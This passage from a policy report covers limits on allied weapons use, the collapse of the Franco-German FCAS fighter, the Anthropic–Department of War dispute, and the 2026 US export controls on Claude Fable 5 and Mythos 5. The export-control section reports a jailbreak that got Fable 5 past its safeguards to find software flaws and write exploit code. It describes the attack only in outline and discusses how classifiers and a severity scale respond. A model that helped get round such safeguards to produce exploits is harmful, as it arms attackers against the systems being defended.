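Orders are also the easiest limit to abandon. A government under attack can permit veto mode overnight, and its partners may find out later or never. Some governments would call this an advantage, because parliaments and commanders, unlike engineers, are accountable for such decisions.

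### Who can change the limit, and who can check it

Partners who agree on a limit should also agree on who may alter it after delivery. The four methods differ a good deal here.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it after delivery | What another partner can check |
|---|---|---|
| The common design | The partners together, or whoever holds the source code and can issue an update | Its own copy, since all copies should be alike |
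| National software and data | The state that loads the file, possibly within hours | The shared core, but not what another state has loaded |
| A national variant | The state that owns it, usually with its contractor | Design documents and tests, if the owner shares them |
| Orders in operations | The government or commander, at once | Only what the other state reports or what others observe |

Inspectors could check a drone's software by calculating a short digital fingerprint from its files and comparing it with the fingerprint of the version the partners approved. But France is unlikely to let German inspectors examine its drones during a war, and an inspection would prove only what was installed that day. A partner that wants a verifiable limit therefore has to build it into the common design and withhold the source code needed to remove it, which an ally with its own weapons industry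 will rarely accept.

### A supplier limits its own government

Until recently, governments set almost all limits on use, either for their own forces or for their customers' forces. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, went to court over limits Anthropic had set on the use of its Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024.

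The following facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

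On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Congress had created the power to apply the label in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by adversaries. No American company had received it before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

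The department argued that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight, and that a supplier that sets its own conditions gains a veto over those decisions. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vital supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

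Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help replace Claude if the department preferred another supplier.

The sabotage claim had the weakest evidence. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The restriction was a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's concern about dependence is stronger. Engineers replace a model with a newly trained one instead of updating it, so a military that relies on Claude needs Anthropic's cooperation for the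 next version. The same is true of any supplier of frontier models, though, and the department was free to choose another one; the legal dispute was about whether it could also punish Anthropic.

Two courts have given different answers, partly because the department used two statutes. On 27 August the district judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology is part of the secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department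 of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, even though it lost the case about the wider ban.

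The White House's June memorandum makes part of the department's position general policy. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable it, or materially change it without approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, but the memorandum's wording is less direct. A promise that a supplier cannot enforce technically may not give it the power to "prevent use", but an agency that dislikes the promise could argue that the threat of a lawsuit does. Practice has been more flexible. Chatham House noted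 reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos, a newer and more powerful model, in cyber operations.

Neither side's wording settles much for allies. "All lawful uses" means something different under French, German and American law, so in a shared system it leaves the limit to each state's orders. Anthropic's surveillance restriction, as the court described it, protected Americans, and the same terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. A European government that wanted similar protection for its own citizens would have to negotiate it separately, and would then have the same difficulty as Anthropic in checking whether the user had kept the promise.

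## Ending a joint programme: the Franco-German fighter

A joint programme can end before anyone has to apply its rules on exports or use. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up the joint fighter at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), nine years after they launched the project. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put the value of FCAS at €100 billion. The companies had not yet built a demonstrator, an experimental aircraft for testing a design in flight.

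### From launch to deadlock

President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched FCAS in July 2017 as an equal partnership under French leadership. When Spain joined in 2019, each country received a third of the work. The common part of the project had seven pillars. Dassault of France led the fighter, Airbus led the drones and the "combat cloud" (a secure network linking aircraft and other forces), and Indra of Spain led the sensors. All seven pillars had to move from one phase to the next together, under a common plan.

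Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, so it had two thirds of the work, while Dassault led with one third.

Trouble began in 2022, when the project moved from concept studies to technology development. RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary from the London defence think tank written shortly before the collapse, reports that political leaders had to step in to settle workshare and the companies' access to each other's existing intellectual property. The next phase was to produce the demonstrators, but in 2025 Dassault and Airbus did not submit the necessary bids. The governments promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one. Another attempt failed in April 2026. In early June Macron and Chancellor Merz discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro and concluded that they could not break the deadlock.

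### Leadership, workshare and the aircraft itself

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, wanted his company to choose the subcontractors and divide the work according to ability. *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026) reports that Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted a share of the technology and the management. Dassault asked for 51 per cent of the demonstrator phase. People in Germany believed it had demanded 80 per cent of the fighter, which Dassault denied.

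Trappier complained that Airbus outnumbered him. Archambault calls this a fig leaf, because all three contractors (Dassault, Airbus in Germany and Airbus in Spain) had to agree, so any one of them could block a decision. That is a fair reply to the complaint about numbers, but it supports Trappier's larger complaint that a company is not really leading if it needs its competitor's consent for every important decision.

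The air forces also wanted different aircraft. Besides the nuclear and carrier roles, which Germany did not need, France wanted the new fighter to replace both the Rafale and the older Mirage 2000. Germany and Spain wanted a successor to the Eurofighter with better stealth and electronic warfare and strong air-to-air abilities. Germany was also buying American F-35s to replace its Tornados, which changed what it needed from the new fighter. The chiefs of defence staff had signed a common requirements document around the time Spain joined, but it evidently left the size of the aircraft open.

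### Whose fault was it?

Both governments pointed to the companies. Macron's office said the German authorities "considered that it was not possible to put further pressure" on them. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed industrial tensions, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026). He also admitted that Germany would not set up the programme the same way again.

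In a note that Tran quotes, the French researcher Jean-Pierre Maulny blamed the governments for agreeing to an equal split in 2017 without asking whether it could work. He argued that they should later have given Dassault a larger share of the fighter because it had more expertise. Archambault's German interviewees blamed Dassault rather than French industry as a whole. Archambault concluded that the companies failed largely because the governments had not decided what they wanted.

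Safran of France and MTU of Germany formed an equally owned joint venture early on to build the FCAS engine, with MTU responsible for the front and Safran for the rear. They cooperated fairly well under the same governments and export laws as the fighter companies. They probably cooperated better than the fighter companies because of the firms involved and how they divided the work. An engine is easier to divide than an airframe, though, and both engine makers were used to joint ventures, so the governments could not simply have copied the arrangement for the fighter.

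Politics in Berlin had also changed. RUSI notes that most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is in Bavaria, whose governing party, the CSU, is part of Merz's coalition. German politicians had once accepted compromises on the fighter to protect a joint tank project, but the German tank industry was now growing quickly without that project. A much larger defence budget also made it easier for Germany to leave the fighter programme.

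### Did different export rules play a part?

The French and German governments had agreed in writing in 2019 on who could block an export, and Spain joined them in the 2021 agreement. None of these officials and analysts lists export licensing among the causes of the collapse. If it had been a hidden cause, one would expect arguments about particular customers or demands to revise the agreement, but the arguments were about control of the design.

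The dispute did involve exports, as a source of income. According to Archambault, Trappier saw little reason to share the benefits of cooperation with Airbus, particularly those from exports. The 2021 agreement limits when Germany may stop a French sale, but it has no rule for dividing the profit between Dassault and Airbus.

Fear of future German vetoes may have made Dassault keener to keep control, but there is no direct evidence for this. The fighter never had a customer, so we can learn little from its collapse about whether the export agreement would have held. The partners' different policies on the use of force mattered more, because they led to different requirements for the aircraft.

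Better legal drafting could not have solved either problem. Although a treaty can restrict a government's right to refuse a licence, it cannot make two competitors want to teach each other how to design fighters. Maulny thought a joint company might have given Airbus and Dassault common interests, but expected that Dassault would have rejected it.

Export rules could still affect Germany's next partnership. RUSI warns that if Germany joined GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, but remained reluctant to sell arms to the Gulf, the partners might be unable to bring in Saudi Arabia.

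### What was left

On 10 June Merz proposed continuing the cooperation with the combat cloud at its centre. The partners planned to keep the name FCAS. Rinke describes this as a mainly symbolic way for Macron to avoid declaring the whole project dead. Aviation Week reported that the drones and the cloud would go on to the next development phase.

Three weeks later, Archambault was much more doubtful. Work had largely stopped, and contracts for the engine, the sensors and the combat cloud had expired or soon would. The engineers could not go further without details of the aircraft that would carry their equipment. He thought any continuation would need new objectives and possibly new teams. The combat cloud probably has the best chance of continuing, because a network can connect two different fighters, while an engine has to fit a particular one.

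The French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of a €2.5 billion investment would help France continue work on a fighter through 2040, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. She had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and the article does not break the sum down by country. Even if the sum covers only French spending, the partners stopped long before the expensive phases.

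German industry also kept what its engineers had learned. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, notes that Germany went through planning and development steps in FCAS that Sweden, a possible new partner, has yet to take. Permission to use a former partner's designs is harder to keep, and it is unclear what happened to the access that the companies granted each other in 2022.

The lost time may matter more than the lost money. Archambault considers it nearly impossible to have a new fighter ready by 2040, when France's nuclear forces will need one.

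### New plans by December 2026

France's armed forces ministry plans to begin a phase in 2027 that should lead to a flying prototype, and to start developing the production aircraft in 2029 (Lausson, *Successeur du Rafale*, 2026). Sweden and India are among the possible partners. In August Trappier gave 2033 to 2035 as the date for a new Dassault aircraft, according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026). If he meant the full successor to the Rafale, that looks optimistic given the ministry's plan. He also said that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries, though it would offer them cooperation. A partner would therefore join a French project on French terms.

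Money is the main difficulty. Trappier puts the cost of a new fighter at less than €50 billion, but the defence economist Renaud Bellais doubts that France can pay for development alone. Vautrin warned in October that defence would receive €6.5 billion less than planned if parliament did not pass the 2027 budget by the end of the year, according to Boursorama's *Programmes d'armement "bloqués"* (2026).

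In Germany, Airbus and seven other companies, including MTU and the missile maker MBDA, formed an alliance called Team Gen 6 within days of the collapse. A group of Spanish firms is working with them, according to *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026). The companies asked Berlin to award contracts by the second half of 2026. Pistorius has since ruled out a purely German fighter because he thinks German industry could not manage one alone. He intends to choose between joining GCAP and starting a new European project by the end of March 2027, according to *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026).

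GCAP is further ahead. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, invited Germany in October to consider taking part. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and preferred to make it an observer, with no part in design or development. Italy strongly denied this and said it backed German membership (Kington, 2026, *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*). RUSI expects German industry to insist on an equal share. The present partners would then have to reopen their division of work, and could have the same argument that ended FCAS.

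Germany's other option is to build a fighter with Spain and Sweden. According to a leaked German defence ministry paper, the three countries have similar military needs, and Airbus and Saab, the Swedish fighter maker, could form a joint venture. But Sweden is still at the concept stage. In September it ordered SEK 2.9 billion of concept work from Saab, including demonstrators, according to Großwald's *FMV Orders SEK 2.9 Billion of Future-Fighter Concept Work From Saab* (2026). The aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s, several years after the GCAP fighter.

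RUSI adds that neither Germany nor Sweden has a ready solution for the engine, and that engine expertise within NATO is mainly American, British and French. With an American engine, Washington would probably gain a say over every export, as it did over the French Scalp missile.

hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reported that on 26 November the German government was still exploring both options. Volker Mayer-Lay, who handles air force matters for Merz's party in the Bundestag, favoured Spain and Sweden, possibly with Canada.

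### Terms for leaving

France had left a joint fighter programme before. In 1985 it quit the project that became the Eurofighter, after similar arguments over leadership and over its wish for a lighter aircraft that could operate from a carrier. Leaving was relatively easy because the partners had not started full development and Dassault was already building the Rafale demonstrator, which flew in 1986. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain went on without France. Both aircraft reached service, although France paid for the Rafale's development alone and found no foreign buyer until 2015.

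In 2026 nobody was left to carry on the common design. A joint programme therefore needs terms for when one partner leaves and the others continue, and for when they all stop. Partners may be reluctant to discuss either at the start, since an easy exit makes each of them less sure of the others' commitment.

The six months' notice in the 2021 agreement is reasonable for an agreement about licences, but far too short for a partner that makes the wings of an aircraft in production, because the others would need years to replace its factory. Before production, partners could naturally leave at the end of a phase. A departing partner could pay its share until then, and the phase could lapse if the companies failed to bid for the next one by a fixed date. Such a deadline might have spared FCAS much of its year of deadlock. The contracts should also allow the parts of a programme that are going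 well to continue alone, though these parts may then no longer fit together.

**Rights to shared designs.** Contracts can separate the designs each company brought from those the partners created together. If France left the hypothetical drone programme, Germany would need continued access to any French code in the recognition software, or would have to rewrite it. France would want to use the jointly written code in its own drones. The partners must also decide who may approve exports of later products that use shared designs. The 20 per cent rule does not settle this, because it counts the parts a partner supplies, not the ideas it contributed.

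**Support for systems in service.** FCAS had no aircraft in service, so its partners avoided the hardest problem, which is maintaining aircraft after a partner leaves. A company that has left the programme may still be the only maker of an aircraft's landing gear. The departing partner should have to keep supplying spares or hand over the drawings and tools needed to make them. The Debré-Schmidt agreements required something similar of a partner that vetoed a sale.

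The 2021 agreement protects only licences that companies request before a withdrawal takes effect. Suppose Germany gives notice on 1 January and leaves on 1 July. A French company that sells armoured vehicles to a Gulf state is covered if its German supplier applies for a licence on 20 June. If the supplier applies on 10 July to export spare parts for the vehicles, Germany can follow its ordinary rules and refuse. To protect a customer that has already bought the vehicles, the agreement's terms would have to keep covering spare parts for as long as the vehicles remain in service.

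## When one ally cuts off access to a frontier AI model

Most users of a frontier model have only hosted access, meaning that the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can end the service within hours, and its government may be able to make it do so. An air force that loses its supply of spare parts can usually fly for some months on its stock, but these users have no reserve. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and allied governments had no warning.

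### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

President Trump had taken a gentler approach ten days earlier. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authority for compulsory licensing. According to Chatham House, an earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days of access, but lobbying shortened the period.

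On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

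At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence, "until further notice", to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

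Under this wording, Anthropic could have continued to serve an American in New York. It would have needed a licence to serve a French engineer, whether in Paris or working in New York on a temporary visa. It would probably also have needed one to serve an American on holiday in Paris, because the requirement covered destinations as well as people. The requirement applied equally to the French and Chinese defence ministries.

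Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to end the requirement.

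On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees, without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Although Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, officials could vet its few users, whereas Fable 5 depended on safeguards they doubted.

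The government was also influencing releases without export orders. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, on the same day, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

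### The reported way round the safeguards

In the June letter, Lutnick gave his reason in general terms. According to Reuters, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

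In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, so the government reluctantly turned to export controls. In Sacks's view, the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon.

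Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

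Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. It also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong. The government's claim is harder to assess, because Anthropic says officials at first gave it only verbal evidence. Unless the government had stronger evidence that it kept secret, the jailbreak was a fault worth fixing but not a good reason to switch off a model worldwide.

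Anthropic fixed the jailbreak with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government's pressure therefore improved safety within weeks, but export law was a clumsy way to do it. It is designed to control who receives a product, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Russian one. Officials who wanted better safeguards had to block foreign users until the company provided them.

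There is also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first measure. Without an agreed scale, an allied government has little basis for judging an American order.

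### Is using a model an export?

The executive order did not prevent any of this. Section 3(c) limits only the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which Lutnick relied on.

He used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions:

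- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

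The regulation concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The department also had to treat the model as a controlled item. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as the drawings for a missile part. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the part of it that most easily fits this definition, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended controls to weights, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Even that rule did not settle whether a whole model counts as technology. Lutnick did not specify which controlled items the Claude models were necessary for.

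Treating remote use as an export was the harder step, because a customer with hosted access never receives the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access that the bill's supporters evidently thought it lacked.

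The department needed the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

The government has two reasonable arguments. Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answers could themselves be technology, for example if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack. This might justify controlling dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole. The government could also point to distillation, in which a competitor copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of the first model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer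 runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein found the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but the blanket ban went well beyond what either argument supports.

No court has ruled on this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The department can therefore send a similar letter to any developer, and the legal objections will still be untested.

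### What the allies lost, and the talks at Evian

Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. European officials had wanted to study what the model meant for banks and other institutions, none of which had access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but its staff were now foreign persons, so Anthropic could not show them the model without a licence.

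The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised exempting "trusted partners" with Lutnick, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. An exemption for countries would resemble Germany's easier treatment of NATO members in arms exports, while an exemption for companies would leave Washington to pick individual European firms.

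At a working lunch, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing access was in the "mutual interest", The National reported. Europeans and Americans use each other's technology, she said, and their financial systems are connected. This is a good argument on security grounds, since an American bank is also at risk if its European counterpart cannot find the flaws in its own software. Chancellor Merz said the new technologies should be available to all countries, but that Europe also had to catch up. President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said after the summit that he expected progress on wider access within weeks.

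No European government had made any part of Fable 5, so the Europeans were asking for a favour. Von der Leyen could offer a large market for industrial AI, but the prospect of lost sales has less influence on an administration that had just cut off Anthropic's American customers as well than it has on Anthropic and its competitors.

The scheme does not seem to have gone beyond talks. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed access for "certain trusted partners", but Chatham House found that all of them were American. Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June, so nobody needed an exemption any more. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the programme only as reported. There is no public sign that the governments have agreed terms for it since. It was still up to Anthropic and the US government to work out foreign access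 to Mythos 5 together.

### Two declarations in November

Later in the year, Washington and several allies signed a pact on AI technology, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, but for a different purpose. The pact belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and energy. The initiative had already held a summit in June, while the ban on Fable 5 was in force. On 25 June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

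News reports differ on how many countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. InternetUA's *Дев'ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Financial Times story, counts nine, including the United States. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from a Chinese news site, cites a State Department announcement of 15 November that lists ten, adding Singapore. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, also lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

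The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, including ports, energy systems and digital platforms, and to set up five working groups. They did not adopt a common control list or any binding export controls, and none of the three accounts mentions a right of access to American models. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that the grouping's commitments are typically non-binding, but he still considers it useful.

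Before the signing, European governments objected to the declaration's vague definitions, its terminology on superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). But the pact also shows that they have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes the advanced lithography machines that the chip industry depends on, and German firms supply precision components. The United States needs European governments to help keep such technology from China, and those governments could ask for more predictable access to models in return.

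In the same month as the pact, nine governments signed a separate text that is easy to confuse with it. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders who signed on 9 November as those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, but the US government did not. The declaration is mainly about testing and reporting incidents. Developers also promise to build in mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but no signatory promises to warn foreign users before a shutdown.

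### How the cut-off compares with arms exports

The June order resembled ordinary supplier control, such as American control over weapon parts under ITAR. The government used a legal power over an American product and had made its allies no promise about how it would use it. But when the US refused to release parts for the Scalp missile, it blocked a future sale, and France kept the missiles it already had. The June order, by contrast, cut off a model that customers were already using. The nearest equivalent in arms exports is cutting off spare parts for aircraft already in service, which takes much longer to have an effect.

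| | Delivered aircraft | Hosted model | Open weights (published, so anyone can copy them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ally holds | The aircraft and a stock of spares | An account | A complete copy of the model |
| What the supplier state can do | Refuse spares and upgrades | Order the developer to close the account | Try to stop later versions |
| When the ally notices | After months or years | Within hours | When its copy becomes outdated |
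| How it gets the system back | Slowly, through new parts and overdue maintenance | Within about a day of a decision | It never lost it |

Access to a hosted model is easy to restore, so each cutoff does less damage, but officials also have less reason to hesitate before ordering one. A government examines the buyer before approving a fighter sale because it cannot recall the aircraft, but it can allow access to a hosted model today and withdraw it next week.

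The same feature makes hosted models safer. If testers find a dangerous fault after release, the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. Allies who want strong safety requirements should therefore want somebody to have this power. Anthropic wrote in June that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The allies object that one government used the power alone, without showing them its evidence. The US government made clear in its June memorandum on national security AI that it does not accept this kind of dependence for itself.

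The controls lasted 18 days, based on the dates in Digital Policy Alert (2026). That is less than a third of the two months that a party to the 2021 agreement has to object to a joint export, and far less than the five years for which Germany held up the Saudi Typhoons. A two-month limit suits arms sales, which take years to negotiate, but it would not have helped anyone in June, because the order hurt cyber defenders who needed the model that week. The immediate high-level talks that the 2021 agreement requires after an objection would have been more useful.

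The order ended quickly largely because it also hurt Americans. When Germany blocked the Typhoons, most of the loss fell on Britain and the other partners. The June order hit Anthropic, a company worth more than $900 billion that was preparing to go public, and cut off its American customers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

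The harm was also smaller than it could have been because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it yet, and customers could go back to an older Claude model. Banning a model that had been part of hospital and bank systems for a year would be much more serious. HSF Kramer advised companies to plan for a sudden loss of access to American models.

Governments and companies can try to avoid American suppliers, as French manufacturers did with German parts. Bitter lists European programmes meant to reduce dependence on the United States, but the largest, the EU's InvestAI, dates from early 2025, before the June order. Replacing a frontier model is harder than replacing a switch, since nobody in Europe makes a model as good as the American ones. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, cannot be withdrawn, but the best are some months behind the American ones.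 The Washington think tank CEPA wrote that the ban angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

The next American order may be narrower. During the ban, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interpreted as an attempt to comply. If the company can tell foreigners from Americans, it will not have to shut a model down for everyone. It would still lose its foreign revenue, but its American customers would have no reason to complain, and the next ban could last much longer than 18 days.

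## Accepting each other's safety tests

When the US government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no obligation to consider the results of the British tests of the model's safeguards. Allies could avoid some disputes like this by agreeing in advance whose tests count. Arms programmes do this through mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test or certificate in place of its own. The most developed example is in military airworthiness, meaning whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

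### Common rules for military aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues a single certificate that allows a civil airliner to fly throughout the EU. Military aircraft are outside this system, so each state's military authority certifies that state's aircraft. Partners who buy the same aircraft could therefore pay for the same tests several times.

On 10 November 2008, 26 European states set up a forum of their military airworthiness authorities under the European Defence Agency (EDA), an EU body. Their roadmap, in EDA's *The European Harmonized Military Airworthiness Basic Framework* (2009), began with common regulations, followed by common certification processes, design codes and a common approach to approving companies. The forum then wrote the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs).

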